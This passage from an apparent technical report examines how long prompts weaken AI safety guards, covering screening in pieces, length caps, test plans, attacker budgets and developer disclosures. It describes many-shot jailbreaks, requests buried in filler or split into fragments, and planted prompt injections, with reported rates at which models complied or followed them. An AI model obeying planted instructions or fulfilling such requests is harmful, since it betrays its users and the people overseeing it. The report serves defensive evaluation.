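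These changes could accompany the failure without causing it, so the researchers also varied what the guards could see. In prompts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words, the six guards flagged 48% of the unsafe inputs. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage, the guards flagged 70%. When the researchers instead showed them only an equal amount of harmless filler, the guards still flagged 24%. This suggests that the guards flagged some of the original 48% without detecting the harmful passage.

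In each guard, the top 5% of attention heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of the attention on the passage. The researchers took the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured the passage over the filler and multiplied their attention to it by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention to the passage therefore influences the verdict. But the gain was less than a third of the gain from hiding the filler, so weaker attention in these heads explains only part of the failure.

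### Screening in pieces

If dilution is the main problem, a developer can split the prompt into pieces, screen each one, and treat the whole prompt as unsafe if the guard flags any of them. A harmful passage of 150 words makes up 0.5% of a 30,000-word prompt but 30% of a 500-word piece.

Chen, Wu and Hu tested this with pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length of the prompt and whether the guard was checking a prompt or a response. They also kept any warning from a first pass over the whole text. Average unsafe recall across six guards rose from 74% to 100% on many-shot attacks and from 65% to 81% on harmful requests surrounded by related text, the attack Shah and colleagues designed. The guards that already did well on long text gained little.

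The extra computation is modest. Even at 32,768 words, the method processed only about three times as many tokens as a single pass. False alarms are the larger cost, because every additional piece is another chance to flag something harmless. Suppose the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently of one another. The chance that it flags at least one of the 60 pieces in a harmless 30,000-word prompt is

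1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%.

To keep false alarms down to 1% of such prompts, the guard could wrongly flag only about one piece in 6,000.

The measured rates were lower than in this example, but they also rose with the number of pieces. The table shows the average percentage of safe prompts that the six guards wrongly flagged, with the number of pieces in brackets.

| Length of prompt | 64-word pieces | 256-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
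|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 22 (4) | 14 (1) | 14 (1) |
| 4,096 words | 44 (64) | 28 (16) | 22 (8) |
| 32,768 words | 75 (512) | 45 (128) | 35 (64) |

Most of the false alarms in the shortest prompts probably came from the safe passages, many of which researchers had written to look harmful. The increase from 14% to 35% in the last column must come largely from the filler. If the filler pieces were independent, flagging about 0.4% of them would produce this increase. Real documents could trigger more false alarms, because Chen, Wu and Hu had removed any Wikipedia text that a group of guards flagged as unsafe.

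False alarms become a serious problem in a million-token window. By Google's rule of thumb, it holds 600,000 to 800,000 words, or at least 1,200 pieces of 500 words. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per piece, the guard would flag more than 99% of harmless prompts of that length. Screening in pieces largely keeps its ability to find harmful text as prompts grow, but the developer can no longer refuse every flagged prompt.

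One remedy is to handle the guard's warnings differently for different attacks. A many-shot prompt has harmful text in most of its pieces, so the developer could block a prompt only when the guard flags at least five. With 60 pieces and a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless prompt would reach that threshold about 0.03% of the time. But this rule would miss a single harmful passage. To catch one, the developer could have a larger model check each flagged piece along with the text around it. The larger model would need to be much more accurate than the guard, or the false alarms would return.

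The researchers also tested sharpening the attention of the heads that usually find unsafe passages, so that these heads concentrate more on the tokens they already score highly. This method keeps the text whole and, on the main benchmark, raised the average false-alarm rate from 17% to 22%, while splitting the text into pieces raised it to 29%. But it detected fewer attacks than splitting did, catching 80% of the many-shot prompts and 75% of the requests surrounded by related text. It also requires access to the guard's internals, so developers can't use it on a guard available only through an API.

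Screening a prompt in pieces can also miss divided requests, whose harmful aim emerges only when the model combines several passages. If the fragments fall into different pieces, the guard never checks them together. In nearly half of the divided requests that Fu and colleagues built, no fragment suggested anything harmful on its own, so a guard that screened the fragments separately would have had nothing to detect. Larger or overlapping pieces would help only when the fragments were close together, and larger pieces bring back some of the dilution.

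A guard can also check the model's answer instead of the prompt. If the guard reads only a short answer, a long prompt can't dilute the harmful content it needs to detect. This could work against both buried and divided requests, as long as the answer is recognisably harmful without the question. But an answer may make sense only alongside the documents in the prompt, and giving the guard those documents makes its input long again. Answers can also be long. When Chen, Wu and Hu surrounded unsafe responses with filler, the guards missed more of them as the text grew. Checking an agent's final answer may also be too late, because the agent may already have sent an email or changed a file.

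### Capping the length

A developer could instead limit how much text a user can submit. Unlike the other defences, this limit makes prompts above a chosen length impossible. Anil and colleagues consider such a limit undesirable because it makes the model less useful.

A cap on prompt length would have to be very low to stop the attack. On Claude 2.0, a limit of 5,000 tokens would have held an attacker to about 16 examples of the usual length and kept the success rate on malicious requests at 6% or less. But it would also have excluded the LongSafety benchmark's average document set, which has about 5,400 words.

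Even that cap would not have stopped attacks that need only a few examples, such as the one that made Claude 2.0 insult users. Many of the failures with filler and divided requests also occurred in prompts short enough to fit under the cap.

A more selective cap could, for example, limit text from unknown websites but let users upload their own long files. This would reduce the number of outsiders who can write into the context window, but users' files may also contain hostile text, and an assistant that searches the web may need many pages to answer a question properly.

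A lower context limit can also make agents less safe, because the software has to compact the history more often and each summary may omit a rule the user set. A developer who lowers the limit to keep hostile text out therefore also needs to store the user's rules outside the history being compacted.

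## How to test and state security when prompts can be very long

Whether a model "resists jailbreaks" depends on conditions such as the length of the prompt. Claude 2.0 gave no harmful answers to requests about deception when the prompt held 4 examples, but gave them 73% of the time with 205 examples. A developer who had tested only the shorter prompt could honestly have called the model resistant. A claim that states its test conditions is more useful because customers can compare those conditions with their own use and outsiders can try to disprove the claim.

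### What the claim should include

Five conditions affect results enough to belong in the claim:

- the length of the prompt in tokens;
- the kind of text that fills it, since related documents weakened some models' refusals more than random text did;
- the position of the hostile part, since a planted instruction in a code review worked 53% of the time on the first line and 87% on the last;
- the interface through which the attacker reaches the model;
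- the attacker's budget, meaning how many tokens and attempts they can spend and whether they can adjust the attack after seeing the model's replies.

Some attacks work only through certain interfaces. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model, describes attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Developers can do this through the programming interface, but users of Claude.ai can't.

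A claim that states these conditions might read: "We sent the assistant 300 harmful requests under each of 36 conditions, through the programming interface, with our standard system message and no outside filters. It fulfilled none of them. The prompts had up to 100,000 tokens and contained harmless documents, examples of compliance, scattered fragments or planted instructions, near the start, middle or end. We made one attempt per request and did not adapt the attacks to the assistant's answers." A customer can see that this claim doesn't cover million-token prompts or persistent attackers.

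The developer should also say what counted as success and how the model did on harmless tasks at the same lengths. Grok 4 Fast completed no harmful or harmless tasks after 200,000 random tokens, so it would have passed a test that counted only harmful tasks.

### Why a curve says more than one success rate

A single success rate describes an attack at only one prompt length. Testing at several lengths shows how the rate changes, which also helps a developer choose a remedy. If an attack already works in short prompts, limiting prompt length won't help. If it starts to work at 50,000 tokens, a limit below that could protect the product while the developer trains the model on longer attacks.

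The result of a security test can depend on the prompt length chosen. Kim and colleagues ran an attack on Llama-3.1-70B with harmless questions and answers as filler. It worked 90% of the time at 2,000 tokens but never at 64,000, so testing only at 64,000 tokens would have missed the vulnerability.

Because long prompts are expensive, a developer may prefer to test short ones and extrapolate. Anil and colleagues suggest using their power law to forecast how long a prompt an attack needs. This is reasonable if longer prompts follow the same law, but tests on short prompts can't show whether they do. With harmful examples in the prompt, the same Llama model complied at most 4% of the time at lengths from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, but 85% of the time at 128,000.

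Extrapolation can even get the direction of a trend wrong. In the tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano refused more of the harmful tasks as the filler grew to 200,000 tokens, but fewer at 800,000 than at 200,000. A trend can reverse like this because the model loses ability, because the prompt exceeds the lengths used in safety training, or because the software starts to cut or summarise the text. Extrapolation can suggest which length to test next, but it shouldn't be the basis for security claims about untested lengths.

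### An attacker's budget in tokens

One way to define an attacker's budget is the total number of tokens that the target model processes over all the attempts. The attacker can spend it on many short prompts or a few long ones. Shah and colleagues compared these strategies for their own attack, which places related harmless text after a harmful request. If the budget is B tokens, the request P tokens and the added text L tokens, the number of attempts is

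N = B/(P + L).

They set P at 100, roughly the length of a HarmBench request. For each request and each length, they ran the attack 100 times and used the share of successes, p, to calculate the chance of at least one success in N attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^N.

They then averaged this over all the requests. The table shows how much added text gave the highest average for two of the budgets.

| Budget (tokens) | Attempts with no added text | Best amount of added text (tokens) | Attempts at that length |
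|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 5 |

At every budget they tried, some added text did better than none. They conclude that it is always more efficient to include it.

Five attempts can beat 500 only if some requests are much less likely to succeed than others. In short prompts, requests to Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 24% of the time on average. If every request had that chance, at least one of 500 attempts at it would almost certainly succeed. The advantage must come from requests that almost never succeed on their own, however often the attacker repeats them.

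But the calculation works badly for these requests. If a request fails in all 100 runs, its estimated p is 0, and the formula predicts that 500 attempts would fail too. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance of seeing no success in 100 runs, yet 500 attempts would produce at least one success about 92% of the time. The estimate for long prompts involves only five attempts, so this error hardly affects it. The comparison therefore probably understates what repeated short attempts can do, especially with larger budgets.

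The formula also leaves out the model's answers, which has the opposite effect because they account for most of the tokens in a short attempt. If each answer had 500 tokens, a budget of 50,000 tokens would cover 83 short attempts instead of 500, but still about five long ones. Shah and colleagues also leave out the work of writing the added text, because the attacker can do that in advance with a small, cheap model.

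The paper doesn't say which model the comparison used, and both budgets in the table are tiny. At OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra, prompts of up to 272,000 tokens cost about $10 per million tokens, and the longest prompts cost about $20 per million. A budget of 50,000 tokens would cost about 50 cents. For $100, an attacker could send about 100,000 plain requests or five prompts that fill the window, but the experiment didn't test budgets of that size. Its short strategy also repeats the same request unchanged, while a real attacker would probably reword it.

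A security claim should give the number of attempts an attacker makes as well as the number of tokens, because the token count alone doesn't reflect the risk of getting caught. A provider may notice 500 refused requests from one account more easily than five long documents.

### How success adds up over several attempts

The formula for N attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has figures that can be used to check this assumption. They come from a benchmark of planted instructions that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government institutes for AI security, and other developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the makers chose because they worked on several models. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column shows the rate expected from 15 independent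 attempts.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 | 38 |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be expected if nearly every attack fails in some scenarios while attacks succeed quickly in others. A developer therefore can't reliably use the success rate for one attempt to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker, and should measure both. The comparison between companies is imperfect because Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards but ran the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

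### A test plan for a document assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that answers questions about uploaded documents and has a window of a million tokens. Its testers choose prompts of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. They place the hostile material near the start, in the middle or near the end, and they use four kinds:

- a harmful request among harmless documents on the same subject;
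- a block of compliance examples that fills half the prompt, followed directly by a harmful request;
- the fragments of a divided request, all within one third of the prompt;
- a planted instruction in one of the documents.

Four lengths, three positions and four kinds of material make 48 conditions. At 300 tokens per example, the block holds one or two examples in the shortest prompts and about 1,700 in the longest.

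The testers run 300 trials in each condition. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So if they see no successes, they can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%.

This holds only if the trials are independent. Three hundred different requests are much closer to independent than 30 requests sent ten times each. At the extreme, if each request either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound rises to about 10%.

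With 48 conditions, some results will also probably look better or worse by chance. If the true rate were 1% in every condition, two or three would probably show no successes, and the worst would probably show seven or eight, or about 2.5%. Repeating the worst condition with new prompts would give a fairer figure. To be 95% confident about all 48 bounds at once, the testers would have to raise each bound to about 2.3%.

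The next table shows what the plan costs, using GPT-6 Astra's prices for input only.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Prompts | Total tokens | Share of tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,600 | 3.6 million | 0.1% | $36 |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 36 million | 0.9% | $360 |
| 100,000 | 3,600 | 360 million | 9% | $3,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,600 | 3.6 billion | 90% | $72,000 |

The full plan uses about 4 billion tokens and costs about $76,000. The longest prompts would have to be about 8% shorter to fit on Astra itself, which would reduce the total cost to about $70,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small research team may not be able to. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped testing GPT-5 on harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens partly because longer tests cost too much.

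The testers could save money by starting with 30 trials in each million-token condition. An attack that works at least 10% of the time has a 96% chance of showing up in those trials. If it does, there is little point in paying for another 270 before fixing the model. Some of the savings could go towards testing at 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 tokens, which would increase the total cost by only 30% and make it harder to miss a narrow peak in the success rate.

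Security tests also need a harmless version of each condition, such as an ordinary question about the same documents. Thirty harmless trials per condition would be enough to detect a collapse in the model's ability, and would add 10% to the cost of testing.

Errors by the judge can matter as much as the number of trials. A judge model that wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful would produce about three false successes in every 300 trials, so a person should read each reported success. Missed successes are harder to find. If the judge misses one in ten, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, and if it misses half, the bound doubles to 2%.

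### The same bound at different lengths

Limiting an attacker's success rate to 1% per attempt protects much less against short attacks than against long ones. An attacker with a million tokens can send one prompt that fills the window or 1,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and attempts were independent, the long prompt would work 1% of the time, while at least one of the short prompts would almost certainly work.

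To show that the short attacks succeed at most 1% of the time in total, the testers would have to bound the rate per attempt at 0.001%. That takes about 300,000 trials without a success, or 300 million tokens. The 300 trials at full length use 300 million tokens as well. The general rule is that the testers need about 300 times the attacker's budget in each condition, whatever the length:

number of trials ≈ 3/(0.01·L/B) = 300·B/L,

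where L is now the length of the whole prompt. Multiplying by L gives 300·B tokens.

Testing all 48 conditions against an attacker with a million tokens would therefore take 14.4 billion tokens and cost about $180,000. The cheaper plan tests the longest prompts enough for such an attacker, but the shorter ones far too little. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, which usually makes repetition less effective, so the rule is conservative.

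### Adaptive attackers

The plan's biggest gap is its fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can read the model's replies, change the prompt and try again. A model may resist every attack its developer has collected and still fail against a new one. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Its results for Claude Mythos 5 suggest how large the difference can be. On the benchmark of fixed attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time. Professional red-teamers attacked the model without safeguards as it used a web browser, and succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The scenarios also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

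The next table shows results for Claude Opus 5 with its reasoning mode on. The coding and computer use tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
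| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and computer use, but the successes in coding covered a third of the scenarios, while those in computer use all came from one. A customer who saw only the success rates would miss this difference. No attempts succeeded in browser use, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as 2.3%.

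These tests may be too harsh because, as Anthropic points out, real attackers usually don't know the exact setting they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. They may also be too lenient, since Shade's coding attacks were developed on earlier models and then transferred to Opus 5. An attacker who tuned them on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Adaptive testing becomes very expensive with long prompts. At 200 attempts for each of 40 scenarios, prompts of 10,000 tokens would use 80 million tokens and cost about $800. Prompts of a million tokens would use 8 billion tokens and cost about $160,000, twice as much as the whole fixed plan.

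Developing attacks in short prompts and then trying the best of them in long ones takes less compute. This could miss attacks that work only in long prompts, and an attack can weaken when the text around it changes. For example, the optimised suffix that Anil and colleagues tested helped greatly in a prompt without examples but much less in prompts with dozens of them. As a compromise, the testers could develop most attacks at 10,000 tokens and start a few searches at full length.

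The plan also leaves out long conversations, instructions that take effect many steps later, rules lost when the context is compacted, and combinations of attacks. Combinations deserve priority because they can shorten the prompt an attacker needs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Developers already publish some of this information. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports that the model acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time after many-shot prompts, nearly the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. This is a useful comparison over time, and it shows that the attack still worked a year after publication. But the passage doesn't give the number of examples or the length of the prompts, which matters because a 25% rate after ten examples would be a much more serious weakness than the same rate after a thousand.

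Anthropic argues there that such weaknesses don't undermine its protections against the most serious harms, because those protections include safeguards separate from the model. This argument depends on how well those safeguards work on long prompts, where many guard models miss harmful passages.

The same card compares conversation lengths. In its automated audits, one model posed as a user and tried to provoke bad behaviour from another. The conversations usually ran to 32 turns, counting both sides, and some ran to 100. The longer ones revealed little additional concerning behaviour, though some included surprising talk of spirituality and gratitude. This is mild evidence that longer conversations alone don't weaken a model's safety training. But 100 short turns may contain few tokens, and the audits covered many behaviours besides answering harmful requests.

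The 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives more detail about attackers. For prompt injection, it reports the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, but it doesn't break down the results by prompt length. In a separate test on elections, Anthropic used 12 scenarios with simulated users who gradually escalated their requests, in 120 conversations of varying length. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of them through the programming interface and in 91% on Claude.ai. Reporting each interface separately is good practice. Anthropic could also report results by conversation length without running more conversations, although with 40 in each of three length groups, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

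Such figures go out of date quickly as new models are released. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 did far better in the computer-use test, but the two tests may use different scenarios.

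OpenAI addresses length more directly, saying that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even when an agent works through a longer sequence of steps. It bases this claim on offline tests and on jailbreak testing by its staff and outsiders. OpenAI gives no length or success rate, and a model that is much more robust than its predecessor can still fail often. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI reports improvements in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Divided requests are dangerous in the same way, but a short context can also be dangerous.

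Developers have a reason to withhold some of these details, since attackers could use a curve to find the lengths that work best. When Anthropic asked another of its models to review part of the Opus 5 card, it said it didn't want to call undue attention to ways of misusing the model. However, an attacker can find a weak length cheaply, since one prompt at each of the plan's four lengths would cost about $21 at Astra's prices. A developer could also fix the weakness first, then publish the curve without the prompts.

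### Rules for designing the product

One way a developer can reduce the number of conditions a product has to withstand is to record who wrote each passage. The software would label text as coming from the developer, the user, a third party or the model, and keep the labels when it compacts the history. It could then preserve the user's rules while letting old web pages expire, and ask for confirmation before sending an email to an address that appears only in third-party text.

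A label doesn't control what the model does with the text, so the model may still follow an instruction in a passage marked as untrusted. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the restrictions that follow from the label, as in the email example. Text with mixed authorship is harder to handle. A summary may combine a user's instruction with a hostile web page, and the user's own file may contain paragraphs copied from elsewhere. If the software gives every mixture the least trusted label, most of a long history will end up untrusted, and users will have to confirm so many actions that they stop reading the warnings.

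Another rule is to limit untrusted text to what the task needs. If one document in 1,000 is hostile and the documents are independent, reducing the number in the window from 500 to 20 lowers the chance of including a hostile one from 39% to 2%. But an attacker can get a page into the top 20 by writing it to match a likely search, and then the limit offers no protection. A strict limit may also exclude the document that contains the answer. The limit works best against hostile text that gets in by chance, and for tasks that need only a few documents.

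A developer who offers a million-token window should also test the guard model at a million tokens, or have it read the prompt in pieces and test how it performs across all of them. If the provider raises the default window, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026, the developer should repeat the tests or keep the product at its old limit. Retesting costs money, and either choice delays a feature customers want. Screening in pieces also raises more false alarms and can miss requests split across pieces.

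Checking what the model is about to do avoids part of this problem, because a command to send an email is short even when the prompt is long. Some of Anthropic's products combine a check on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both switched on, the number of browser scenarios in which an attack on Mythos 5 succeeded fell from 71 to zero. But the same command can be harmless or harmful depending on the documents behind it. A classifier given only an email to an outside accountant can't determine whether it came from the user's request or a planted instruction, and if it needs the whole history to decide, it has to process the same long input as the model.
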